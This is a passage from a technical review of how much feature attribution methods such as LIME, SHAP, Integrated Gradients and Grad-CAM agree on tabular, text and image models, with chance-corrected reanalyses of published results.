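When the ten pairs of methods were ordered by top-k overlap, the order was only moderately stable across networks. Kendall's tau between the orders from two networks averaged 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the table, with standard deviations of up to 0.31. These averages are probably too high, because Müller and colleagues left out every correlation that was not statistically significant. With ten pairs, that removes most values between −0.5 and 0.5. An analyst who finds that two methods agree well on one network therefore can't assume they will agree well on another with nearly identical accuracy.

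The order was much more stable on two of the tables when measured by the Euclidean distance between the raw scores, with averages of 0.94 and 0.95. The two measures conflict particularly on Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which were typically the least similar of the ten pairs on Dry Bean and Breast Cancer by top-k overlap, but the second most similar on all three tables by Euclidean distance.

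The size of the scores probably explains this. Euclidean distance is small whenever both methods return small numbers, whatever their order. Scores of (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02) rank two features in opposite order but are only 0.014 apart, while (2, 1) and (0.02, 0.01) rank them the same way and are 2.2 apart. In these experiments, KernelSHAP and LIME returned larger scores than the gradient-based methods, so pairs that included either one tended to have large distances. Overlap is the relevant measure for someone who reads a list of top features.

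Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad were the closest pair by distance on all three datasets and typically had the second-highest overlap on Dry Bean and Breast Cancer. No pair of methods disagreed strongly on every dataset by every measure. Müller and colleagues conclude that people who want methods with diverse results have to find them by trial and error.

Before comparing methods, the researchers tested how many samples each one needed. They ran KernelSHAP ten times on the same prediction and measured the average distance between the runs. The next table gives the results by number of samples per run.

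| Table | Features (d) | 25 samples | 50 samples | 75 samples | 125 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

KernelSHAP's regression needs at least d + 1 samples, which is 31 for Breast Cancer and 35 for Ionosphere. With 25 samples, KernelSHAP returned meaningless numbers on both. Ionosphere had problems even at 50, perhaps because some random samples repeat information in others. At the time, 25 was the default in Captum, the software library the researchers used. Someone who kept that default while comparing KernelSHAP with another method on these tables would have found severe disagreement caused entirely by too few samples. Müller and colleagues used 300 samples.

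### LIME and SHAP on credit applications

Applied papers often compare only LIME and SHAP. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, did so for a credit model that combines four boosted-tree models with a neural network. They turned the data's 11 columns into 17 features by splitting categorical columns, such as loan purpose, into separate ones. They averaged the size of the SHAP scores over 100 applicants, calculated LIME scores for 50, and compared the two overall rankings.

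The top-10 lists shared eight features. Kendall's tau between the orders was 0.43, with a p-value of 0.18. Pratama and Tseng conclude that the methods agree on which features matter but not on their order.

The contrast between overlap and order mostly disappears after a correction for chance. Two random top-10 lists from 17 features share 5.9 features on average, so an overlap of 0.80 corrects to 0.51, not far from the tau of 0.43 for order. The p-value for order is consistent with a comparison of only the eight shared features, where a tau of 0.43 means the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. With so few features, a real similarity in order could easily fail to reach significance. The overlap isn't much stronger evidence, since random lists would share eight or more features about 5% of the time.

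The same paper treats changes in the sign of some features' scores as a form of instability. For example, the most common sign for applicant income appeared in only 53% of cases. But a SHAP score compares an applicant with the average. If higher income always lowered the risk, applicants with above-average income would have negative scores and those with below-average income would have positive ones, so a nearly even split could be correct.

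### Network traffic and access logs

The highest agreement comes from *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a paper on detecting suspicious access to cloud services. It reports that LIME and SHAP gave the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk decisions. In most of the exceptions, two features had nearly equal SHAP scores.

It is unclear whether LIME and SHAP explained the same model. LIME explained an Isolation Forest, a model that flags unusual records, and the paper describes the fast version of SHAP for trees as incompatible with it. The paper presents the result as consistency across model architectures. If the SHAP scores came from another model, the 91.4% figure reflects the similarity of the two models as well as that of the two methods.

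Attribution methods can also disagree strongly in intrusion detection. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method that looks for a set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction. For one kind of attack, the feature dTtL appeared in 98.4% of VoTE-XAI's explanations but had a SHAP score of 0. Another feature appeared in 92.3% and had a SHAP score of 0.24.

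All the features that SHAP ranked highly also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations, but SHAP gave low scores to many others that VoTE-XAI selected. This would make sense if those features rarely change the prediction but could do so in unusual cases. Their average effect would be small, but the prediction couldn't be guaranteed without them. The study compares how often VoTE-XAI selects a feature with how highly SHAP scores it, so its figures can't be converted into feature agreement.

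Settings within a single method can matter as much as the choice between methods. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LIME with three kinds of classifier on four network traffic datasets. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME returned the same top features on every run. When a variant that draws and repairs its samples differently was used on those six, the Jaccard index between runs fell to an average of 0.575, with individual values from 0.39 to 0.86. An index of 0.575 corresponds to a feature agreement of about 0.73.

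The same change in sampling reversed the order of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in a test of which method was most faithful to the neural networks. With standard settings, Integrated Gradients scored 0.57 and DeepLIFT, which passes credit back through the network relative to a reference input, scored 0.51. With the modified sampling, DeepLIFT scored 0.54 and Integrated Gradients 0.43. SHAP came first and LIME last both times.

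### Agreement with a model's coefficients

Some studies compare attributions with the coefficients of a linear model instead of with each other. Li, Deng and Barnard (2024), in *EXAGREE*, did this for a logistic regression on Adult Income, a table of census data. They averaged each method's scores over all people and compared the method's top quarter of features with the top quarter by coefficient.

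LIME, Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each had a feature agreement of 1.00 with the coefficients. SHAP and Gradient times Input reached 0.50, while a random ranking reached 0.75. The random result was a fluke, which shows that one comparison of two overall rankings can establish little. The values move in steps of 0.25, which suggests lists of four features, and a random list of four out of sixteen would share at least three with the correct list about 3% of the time.

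SHAP's low score is probably due more to the averaging than to SHAP itself. The comparison also covers signs, which implies that Li and colleagues averaged signed scores. In a logistic regression, a feature's positive and negative SHAP scores largely cancel out over a whole population because they measure deviations from the average, so mostly noise remains. Averaging the absolute values, as Pratama and Tseng did, avoids the cancellation.

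Two other details suggest that the implementation matters. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline should rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient times Input does, but here one scored 1.00 and the other 0.50, probably because this benchmark's version of Integrated Gradients omits the final multiplication by the feature's value. The four methods that ranked the features exactly as the coefficients do had a sign agreement of 0, most likely because the scores and the coefficients referred to opposite classes. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking whether two disagreeing methods explain the same output of the model and score the same units, which would probably have caught the sign problem here.

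*$\phi$-Table* (2025) covers more tables, with results for random forests trained on seven datasets, repeated 20 times each. It compares the top features according to SHAP with the top features according to the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the forest's output. The lists matched completely on Airfoil Self-Noise and Combined Cycle Power Plant, and differed on Air Quality and California Housing, among others. But the airfoil table has only five input features and the power plant table four. If k, the number of top features compared, was close to those numbers, the lists had little or no room to differ.

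Few figures on agreement are available for clinical data. *Challenges of Estimating Global Feature Importance in Real-World Health Care Data* (2023) used electronic health records to examine the choice between importance methods. It warns that the methods disagree and that practitioners need guidance on how to respond.

### Which findings recur

The table lists the comparisons of top features and gives the chance level of feature agreement where it can be calculated from k and d or from their ratio.

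| Study and data | d | k | Chance level | Methods | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krishna and colleagues, COMPAS | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | Six | Logistic regression, neural network | Strong agreement within the two groups of gradient-based methods, strong disagreement between them |
| Krishna and colleagues, German Credit | 20 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.25 to 1 | Six | Logistic regression, neural network | Same pattern, less agreement |
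| Müller and colleagues, Dry Bean | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | Five | 99 neural networks | Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients typically last of ten pairs |
| Müller and colleagues, Breast Cancer | 30 | 8 | 0.27 | Five | 100 neural networks | Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients typically last of ten pairs |
| Müller and colleagues, Ionosphere | 34 | 8 | 0.24 | Five | 51 neural networks | Moderately stable order of pairs |
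| Pratama and Tseng, credit risk | 17 | 10 | 0.59 | SHAP, LIME | Stacked ensemble | Feature agreement 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues, Adult Income | – | 25% of d | 0.25 | Six, each against the coefficients | Logistic regression | Feature agreement 0.50 to 1.00 |
| *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, access logs | – | 3 | – | SHAP, LIME | Isolation Forest for LIME | Same top three in 91.4% of cases |
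| *$\phi$-Table*, seven tables | – | – | – | SHAP, linear coefficients | Random forest | Full match on two tables, differences on others |

The most dependable finding is that Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad give similar results. This holds on COMPAS, German Credit, the tables of Müller and colleagues, and the life-expectancy data in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients also repeatedly differ when researchers compare ranks or top features, but not when they compare raw scores by Euclidean distance.

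Agreement between LIME and SHAP varies much more. Some of that variation must come from the software, since LIME can return either slopes or contributions, and SHAP results depend on the reference data and on how the analyst averages them. The studies also count agreement differently. If two methods name the same top three features in 91.4% of cases and share two of the three in the rest, their average feature agreement is 0.97. But an average feature agreement of 0.914 could mean the lists match completely in only 74% of cases.

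## How much methods agree on text and images

Krishna and colleagues' text experiments used short news items, each on one of four topics. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time, to recognise the topic. It was right 91% of the time, much better than the models they had trained on tables. They ran the six attribution methods on 7,600 test items and compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of the words in an average item.

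Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but two methods can score this low while choosing the same features. Two lists of the same eleven words in unrelated orders would have an average rank agreement of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Feature agreement, which ignores order, was 0.61 for Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input, so their lists shared six or seven of the eleven words. For a text of 44 words, the chance level is 0.25 and the corrected agreement is 0.48. The true corrected figure is probably somewhat lower because the texts vary in length. It would be about 0.42 with the even mix of 22-word and 66-word texts from the earlier example.

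These two methods agree fairly well on text, which is surprising because they disagreed strongly on COMPAS. Multiplying by the input may explain the difference. Gradient times Input gives almost no score to a table column with a value near zero. But the vector that represents a word is rarely close to zero as a whole, so a word with a large gradient will often have a large product too.

The gradient-based methods agreed more with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP, and the gap was wider at k = 11 than at k = 3. LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. LIME also agreed most with the other methods on COMPAS. The researchers again took enough samples (500 for each method) for the scores to settle, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

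### Recurrent networks and transformers

Agreement on text depends heavily on the model. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five attribution methods on a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer that relates every word directly to every other. Both networks were trained for the same tasks, and DistilBERT was more accurate on all five datasets.

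The researchers measured agreement between methods with Kendall's tau over all the tokens in a text. Excluding pairs of methods in which one is built on the other, tau averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. This means that, on average, two methods put 71% of token pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance.

The next table gives Kendall's tau for three pairs of methods, with the BiLSTM's value before DistilBERT's. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative. For MNLI and SNLI, the models predict whether one sentence follows from another, and for Quora, whether two questions are duplicates. Grad-SHAP estimates Shapley values using Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP estimates them using DeepLIFT.

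| Dataset | LIME and Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.70 / 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.87 / 0.05 | 0.81 / 0.04 |
| MNLI | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Quora | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.05 |

On the BiLSTM, the methods agreed much more on single reviews than on pairs of texts, probably in large part because classifying pairs depends more on interactions between words. If the network classifies a review largely by adding up the contributions of separate words, it behaves like a linear model, on which these methods would agree. To detect whether two sentences contradict each other, it has to compare the words in one with the words in the other. DistilBERT relates words to each other in every task,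 which may be why the methods agreed little on it even for reviews.

The last column shows that Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP rankings for DistilBERT are barely more alike than random ones. This matters because an analyst who reports "SHAP" could have used either method.

### Attention weights as explanations

Neely and colleagues mainly wanted to examine an argument about attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of a text. Jain and Wallace had argued in 2019 that attention is not an explanation, partly because its rankings correlate weakly with those of attribution methods. Neely and colleagues also found a weak correlation, 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT.

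On DistilBERT, the attribution methods agreed even less with one another than with attention, with a correlation of 0.11. If weak correlation with other methods disqualified attention, it would disqualify these attribution methods too. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement can't be used to test a method's quality unless the correct ranking is known.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer follow-up paper, shows how misleading a correlation over all tokens can be. In one film review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked fairly similar, yet Kendall's tau averaged 0.01 across the methods. Most words in a sentence matter little to its sentiment, and the nearly arbitrary ranking of those words dominates the measure.

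Short lists avoid this problem, but the methods still disagree, as the news results show. In another of the paper's examples, about whether one sentence follows from another, the methods highlighted visibly different words. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition about the task. That would favour plausible explanations over ones that reveal an unexpected fault in the model.

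### Words that different methods prefer

Studies differ on which methods agree most on text. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues ran six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that scores groups of neighbouring words together, agreed most. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient times Input was in the group with the least agreement. Krishna and colleagues had found the most agreement among gradient-based methods, including these two.

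The studies differ in model, task, version of SHAP and handling of signs. Krishna and colleagues picked the top words by absolute value, while Kamp and colleagues picked those with the highest signed values. In the study by Kamp and colleagues, the Vanilla Gradient scores appear to have been all positive, since counting only positive scores left the number of selected words unchanged, but many Gradient times Input scores were negative. A word with a large gradient could therefore top the Vanilla Gradient list and be missing from the Gradient times Input list because its score there was strongly negative. This alone would lower the agreement between the two methods.

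In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked at the kinds of words each method selects. About 10% of the top-4 tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients, Gradient times Input and a related method were punctuation marks. Both sentences in almost every input end with a full stop, so full stops can hardly help the model choose an answer. The researchers suggest that these methods may locate the important words only roughly.

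Human annotators marked the words they considered important. Vanilla Gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP had word preferences closer to the annotators' than the other methods did, and these three also agreed more with each other. Most differences in word preference between the three methods and the others were statistically significant, while none within either group were.

Methods can also pick different words from the same phrase. The researchers examined 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", that Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input had both selected. Vanilla Gradient chose the noun in 99% of them. In nearly half of those cases, Gradient times Input chose the determiner. Neither method often chose both words. When the two methods choose different words, a token-level comparison counts this as a disagreement, although both methods point to the same phrase.

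*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for such biases more directly. It examines six attribution methods on two language classifiers, and one of its tasks uses artificial sequences of only full stops and commas. The methods still systematically favoured certain positions and token types. Two methods with different built-in biases will disagree to some extent on any text.

### From tokens to phrases

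The 2024 study also compared the same attributions at two levels, tokens and phrases. Its inputs averaged 24.4 tokens, which a parser grouped into an average of 15.3 phrases. A phrase counted as selected if at least one of its tokens was on a method's list. The model, predictions and scores were the same at both levels.

Average agreement@k was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Randomly placed selections, used to estimate chance agreement, scored 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. By this estimate, agreement exceeds chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases, so grouping tokens into phrases seems to reveal agreement that comparing individual tokens misses.

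However, those chance levels assume that each method selects four tokens. The lists behind the agreement figures vary in length with the method and the sentence, averaging between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens, and longer lists overlap more by chance. To account for this, Kamp and colleagues also compared each method with a shuffled version of its own scores. The table uses the averages of these baselines to correct both results.

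| Methods | Unit | Agreement@k | Shuffled scores | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME and Partition SHAP | Tokens | 0.78 | 0.565 | 0.49 |
| LIME and Partition SHAP | Phrases | 0.82 | 0.645 | 0.49 |
| Average of all pairs | Tokens | 0.61 | 0.577 | 0.08 |
| Average of all pairs | Phrases | 0.69 | 0.660 | 0.09 |

After this correction, grouping words into phrases barely improves agreement. Grouping removes some trivial disagreements, such as when one method picks "the" and another picks "ships" from the same phrase. But it also makes chance matches more likely, because two methods choosing words at random are more likely to pick from the same phrase than to pick the same word. In this dataset, the two effects nearly cancel out.

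The average corrected agreement is low because some pairs of methods agree no more than chance would predict. Integrated Gradients had a token agreement of at most 0.59 with any other method, and 0.60 with its own shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues call Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input unreliable, but this test is slightly too strict because the shuffled version selects about as many tokens as the original, which averaged 7.3. Random lists of 7.3 and 4.5 tokens would score only about 0.57. Even so, the two methods have little in common with the others on this task.

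### Sentences and documents in large language models

Word scores are hard to read when the prompt is long, so analysts of large language models often score sentences or whole documents instead. Sarpong and Commey note that analysts can also score sub-tokens, spans, system prompts or retrieved passages, and that even methods that work at several levels require the analyst to choose the level in advance.

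There are at least two ways to score a sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores of its tokens, but notes that perturbation-based methods can remove the whole sentence and measure the effect. These procedures can rank sentences differently even for the same model and prompt.

Suppose one sentence has twenty words, one scoring 0.9 and the rest 0, and another has five words scoring 0.1 each. Averaging the word scores ranks the short sentence first (0.1 against 0.045), while summing them ranks the long sentence first (0.9 against 0.5). Scoring a sentence by removing it can give yet another result. If a sentence states a date twice, removing either mention alone may not change the model's output, but removing the whole sentence takes the date out of the input.

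Analysts also need to define which output they are explaining. A classifier has one score to explain, but a language model generates a sequence in which each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. An analyst can ask what led to the next token or which parts of the prompt led to the whole answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that one method produces different attribution maps for these two questions, so analysts using the same method can appear to disagree when they have asked different questions. The paper also warns against treating attribution to earlier output as an explanation of the prompt's role.

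The figures above from Neely, Kamp and their colleagues come from classifiers with at most a few hundred tokens of input. They show that agreement is still low on small transformers, but they may not apply to generated text.

### Pixels and superpixels

Krishna and colleagues found both their highest and their lowest agreement on images. They explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Their rank agreement, which counts a feature only if both methods give it the same rank, was 0.85. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The other gradient-based pairs also disagreed strongly.

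Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary greatly with the granularity of the image representation. That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it because it uses different methods at each granularity. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods that differ mainly in how they weight their samples, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed strongly even on COMPAS, where both scored the same seven columns.

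LIME and KernelSHAP also received the same segments, taken from PASCAL VOC, an image collection in which people have outlined objects such as dogs, cars and chairs. If each method had divided the image itself, the boundaries would have differed, and the two maps could not have matched exactly even if their scores were similar.

Such outlines probably leave many photographs with only a few segments, including the background. High feature agreement then means little, since top-3 lists from four segments would score 0.75 by chance. The rank correlation of 0.90 is more convincing because its chance level is 0. Still, deciding whether the dog or the background mattered more is easier than ranking 50,000 pixels.

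The pixel result may depend on the signs of the scores. Image classifiers usually receive standardised pixel values, about half of which are negative. If the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's value, while SmoothGrad doesn't. If pixels were ranked by signed scores, this multiplication would reverse the sign of about half of them, and the correlation could be near zero even if both methods gave the same pixels scores of large magnitude. Ranking by absolute value would avoid this.

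A better-controlled test would add up each method's scores within each PASCAL VOC segment, then compare the totals for Integrated Gradients with those for SmoothGrad. This would reduce the number of features while keeping the methods and photographs the same, as Kamp and colleagues did for text by moving from tokens to phrases.

### Why pooling pixels raises agreement

Gradient-based methods often produce pixel scores with fine-grained noise, which led Smilkov and colleagues to propose SmoothGrad. Averaging the scores over a region removes much of this noise.

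Suppose that each method's score for a pixel is the sum of a signal, shared by both methods and constant within a region, and independent noise. Let r be the correlation between the two methods' pixel scores. If the analyst averages the scores over regions of n pixels, the correlation between the region scores is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

A pixel correlation of 0.01 becomes 0.50 for regions of 100 pixels. A segment that covers a fifth of a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 10,000 pixels. For regions of that size, even a pixel correlation of 0.001 would become 0.91. Agreement can therefore rise from almost none to very high without any change in the methods.

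Real noise is not fully independent between pixels, so the gain from pooling would be smaller. More importantly, pooling can't remove a difference in what the methods measure. If their region-level signals have a correlation of 0.3, averaging moves the measured correlation closer to 0.3 but no higher. Pooling helps when methods highlight neighbouring pixels of the same object, but not when one highlights a dog and the other the grass.

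Smooth maps also make chance agreement harder to judge. For 50,176 independent pixels, the correlation between random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.004, so a correlation of 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence that two maps are similar. But neighbouring pixels in a smooth map have nearly the same score. Grad-CAM, for example, typically computes its scores on a coarse grid inside the network and enlarges it to the size of the image. A seven-by-seven grid has at most 49 independent values, so the standard deviation is about 0.14 and a correlation of 0.3 is only two standard deviations above chance.

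*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) similarly suggests that Grad-CAM may have been more consistent than LIME across different networks because its low-resolution maps spread similar values over large areas, although noise in LIME could also explain the difference.

### Medical images

Recent results on medical images fall between Krishna and colleagues' two extremes. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared three methods on a small pilot set of blood smears. It measured the overlap between highlighted regions with the Jaccard index and the similarity of the full maps with rank correlation. The last column converts the Jaccard index to feature agreement, assuming the two regions have the same area.

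| Pair | Jaccard index | Rank correlation | Equivalent feature agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

LIME and SHAP were the least similar pair here, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP nearly matched on Krishna and colleagues' photographs. The two studies used different models and images, and perhaps different versions of SHAP, so the shared segments may not fully explain the contrast. Either way, the 0.90 does not hold for LIME and SHAP on images in general.

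In one example from the blood smears, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores thinly over the image. Grouping pixels into larger regions would not make the three methods agree.

Another malaria study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), mapped where methods agree. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which both produce coarse maps from a network's internal features, agreed on the centre of the parasite and differed mainly around its outer boundary in one of the networks. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which scored pixels, the areas of agreement and disagreement both looked like random speckle. This fits the idea that pixel-level noise hides agreement between methods, but the comparison again changes the methods as well as the unit being scored.

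Attribution methods agreed less on chest X-rays. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on a network that recognises five lung and heart conditions as well as healthy patients. They found consistently low overlap between each method's highest-scoring few per cent of pixels. They had expected high overlap at small percentages if the methods reliably found the important features.

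That expectation can fail because the maps have different shapes. Suppose LIME and Grad-CAM both highlight the same region, which covers 15% of the X-ray. If LIME treats the region as one superpixel, every pixel in it has the same score, so the selection of its top 5% is arbitrary. Grad-CAM's scores vary within the region, and its top 5% are the pixels near the peak. The two lists would then share only a third of their pixels on average. The overlap would shrink further with a cutoff below 5%.

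It can't explain everything that Rafferty and colleagues found. A radiologist reviewed explanations for 60 of the X-rays, rated most of them clinically irrelevant, and noted that the methods often highlighted clear parts of the lungs or areas outside them. The network may have relied on those areas, in which case the explanations would be accurate and the model would be at fault. The ratings don't show whether the model or the attribution method was wrong.

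### Vision transformers

Most evidence about attributions for images comes from convolutional networks such as ResNet, which process an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on a convolutional network and seven transformer designs. They measured each method's quality, such as how well it located objects and how stable its maps were, but not how much the maps overlapped.

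The methods that did best on the convolutional network often did not do best on the transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives located objects well on most designs but poorly on those with a simplified form of attention. Some transformers restrict attention to small windows, which can leave visible window edges in gradient-based maps. Changing the architecture affects some methods much more than others, so two methods that agree on a ResNet may not agree on a transformer. The size of the effect on agreement can't be known without comparing the maps directly.

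The same experiments show again that a coarse unit can inflate a method's score. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest when Nishankar and colleagues checked whether a map pointed inside a rectangle drawn around the object. When they used the object's exact outline instead, they found that much of this advantage came from the rectangle being an easier target.

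## Whether disagreement grows with the number of features

In the 2022 version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues gave two reasons to suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features. The six methods agreed less on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. They also agreed less on news items, which average about 44 words, than on the tabular datasets.

The paper suggests that more features allow more combinations of ranks and signs, which makes it less likely that two methods give consistent results. Seven features have 645,120 possible combinations of order and sign, and twenty have about 2.6 × 10²⁴. But this growth makes agreement less likely only if the methods' results are partly random. Two methods that compute the same quantity return the same ranking, however many other rankings are possible. The argument is therefore mostly about chance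 agreement and does not establish whether the methods themselves diverge.

Bordt and colleagues make the stronger claim that two methods can give entirely different explanations in high dimensions, which they equate with real-world problems. But they illustrate this with a figure from an income dataset with 12 features, and they don't test what happens as features are added. The ambiguity they describe evidently doesn't require many features, since in another figure they show LIME and SHAP scores for a prediction based on only eight and ask the reader whether the two are similar or different.

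They also counted counterfactual explanations, which are changes to an input that would reverse the decision, such as a higher income. On German Credit, they found more than 100 for every applicant. More features allow more such changes, since there are 190 ways to pick two features to alter from twenty, but only 21 ways from seven. But all of these explanations can be true at once, so their number shows how much choice a bank has when it explains a refusal and is little evidence of how far apart two attributions are.

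Bordt and colleagues also note that many methods run the model on inputs unlike any in the training data, where training barely constrains the output. They use this to explain why similar models can receive different attributions. It could also make methods disagree about a single model, because LIME and KernelSHAP depend on altered inputs, while Vanilla Gradient uses only the actual one. This is a better reason to expect disagreement to grow with the number of features, since every added feature creates new ways for an altered input to be unrealistic.

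### Two tables and a text dataset

Krishna and colleagues compared COMPAS and German Credit using the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the features in each table, so feature agreement has the same chance level on both. However, the measures they cite as lower on German Credit are rank agreement and signed rank agreement, whose chance levels depend only on the number of features. At each percentage, random rankings would have an average rank agreement of 0.14 on COMPAS and 0.05 on German Credit, and an average signed rank agreement of 0.07 and 0.025. Some of the decline from COMPAS to German Credit would therefore appear even if the methods ranked features at random on both tables.

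Correcting for chance wouldn't make the comparison entirely fair, because exact positions are harder to match in a longer ranking. Suppose two methods' positions for a feature typically differ by 5% of the ranking's length. With seven features, that is about a third of a place, so most positions would match, but with 20 features it is a whole place, and most would not.

The tables also differ in their number of training examples. The German Credit network has roughly 11,000 weights but was trained on only 800 applicants, while the COMPAS network had nearly five times as many examples. The output of a network fitted to so little data may curve sharply between training examples, which would make the methods disagree more. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the methods also agreed less on German Credit when the model was a logistic regression.

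The comparison between tables and text changes even more factors at once, including the type of model and the number of samples. LIME and KernelSHAP used 286 samples per feature on COMPAS, 100 on German Credit and about 11 on an average news item. The scores had nearly converged at those sample sizes, so the difference in sampling may not matter much for the top words. But the least important words can have nearly equal scores, so small errors can reorder them.

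At least one pair of methods also contradicts the trend, since Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input agreed better on the news items than on COMPAS. Neely and colleagues found that the methods they compared agreed far less on DistilBERT than on a BiLSTM with the same texts. If the model alone can make that much difference, it is hard to attribute a gap between tables and texts to the number of features.

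### Four tables with 7 to 128 features

The 2024 version of the paper by Krishna and colleagues includes a more direct test. It compares the six methods on neural networks trained on COMPAS, German Credit, Forest Cover Type and the gas measurements dataset. Forest Cover Type has 54 features, although the paper also gives the number as 45. The test uses rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement over all features. These measures are suitable because their chance levels do not depend on the number of features.

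The researchers saw no drastic change in disagreement as the number of features went from 7 to 128, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods on the gas data. The 2024 version also drops the statement that the text results suggest disagreement may worsen with more features. It still gives the number of features as a possible reason for the German Credit result, but describes disagreement there as similar to or stronger than on COMPAS.

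Sampling error is one possible reason for the drop on the gas data. The paper reports using 2,000 samples for COMPAS and German Credit but gives no number for the two wider tables. If LIME used 2,000 samples on all four, its standard error would be 3% of the average score with seven features and 59% with 128, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of its sampling error. LIME would need about 670,000 samples with 128 features to match its precision with seven.

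Such noise would mainly affect the two methods whose correlations fell, because the gradient-based methods get all 128 derivatives from each gradient computation. If the standard deviation of the scores equals their average, a standard error of 59% of that average would limit LIME's correlation with a noise-free method to about 0.86. If a few features have most of the importance, the remaining scores are much smaller than average, and noise would change their ranks more.

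The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP would help test this explanation. Their sampling errors are independent, so noise should lower their correlation with each other as well as with the gradient-based methods. If the two still agreed closely on the gas data, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the way they switch features off.

Switching features off is a particular problem on this dataset. Its 128 features are eight summary numbers from each of 16 chemical sensors, so many are closely related. LIME and KernelSHAP can change one summary of a sensor's response and leave the other seven unchanged, which produces readings that no real sensor would give. Bordt and colleagues describe this problem. Here it comes from correlation between features, so a table with 128 independent features might not have it.

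Forest Cover Type has 54 columns, but 44 of them are yes-or-no codes for four wilderness areas and 40 soil types. Each patch of forest has a "yes" for exactly one area and one soil type, so the columns encode only 12 facts about it. Counted this way, Forest Cover Type has fewer features than German Credit.

### The measure can decide the answer

The choice of measure can entirely determine whether agreement appears to fall as features are added, as the table below shows for the dense and sparse cases introduced earlier. In the dense case, importance is spread over all the features, and the logarithms of the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8. In the sparse case, both methods rank the same five strong features first, in the same order, and the rest at random. The values are expected averages, and those for top-5 agreement in the dense case are approximate.

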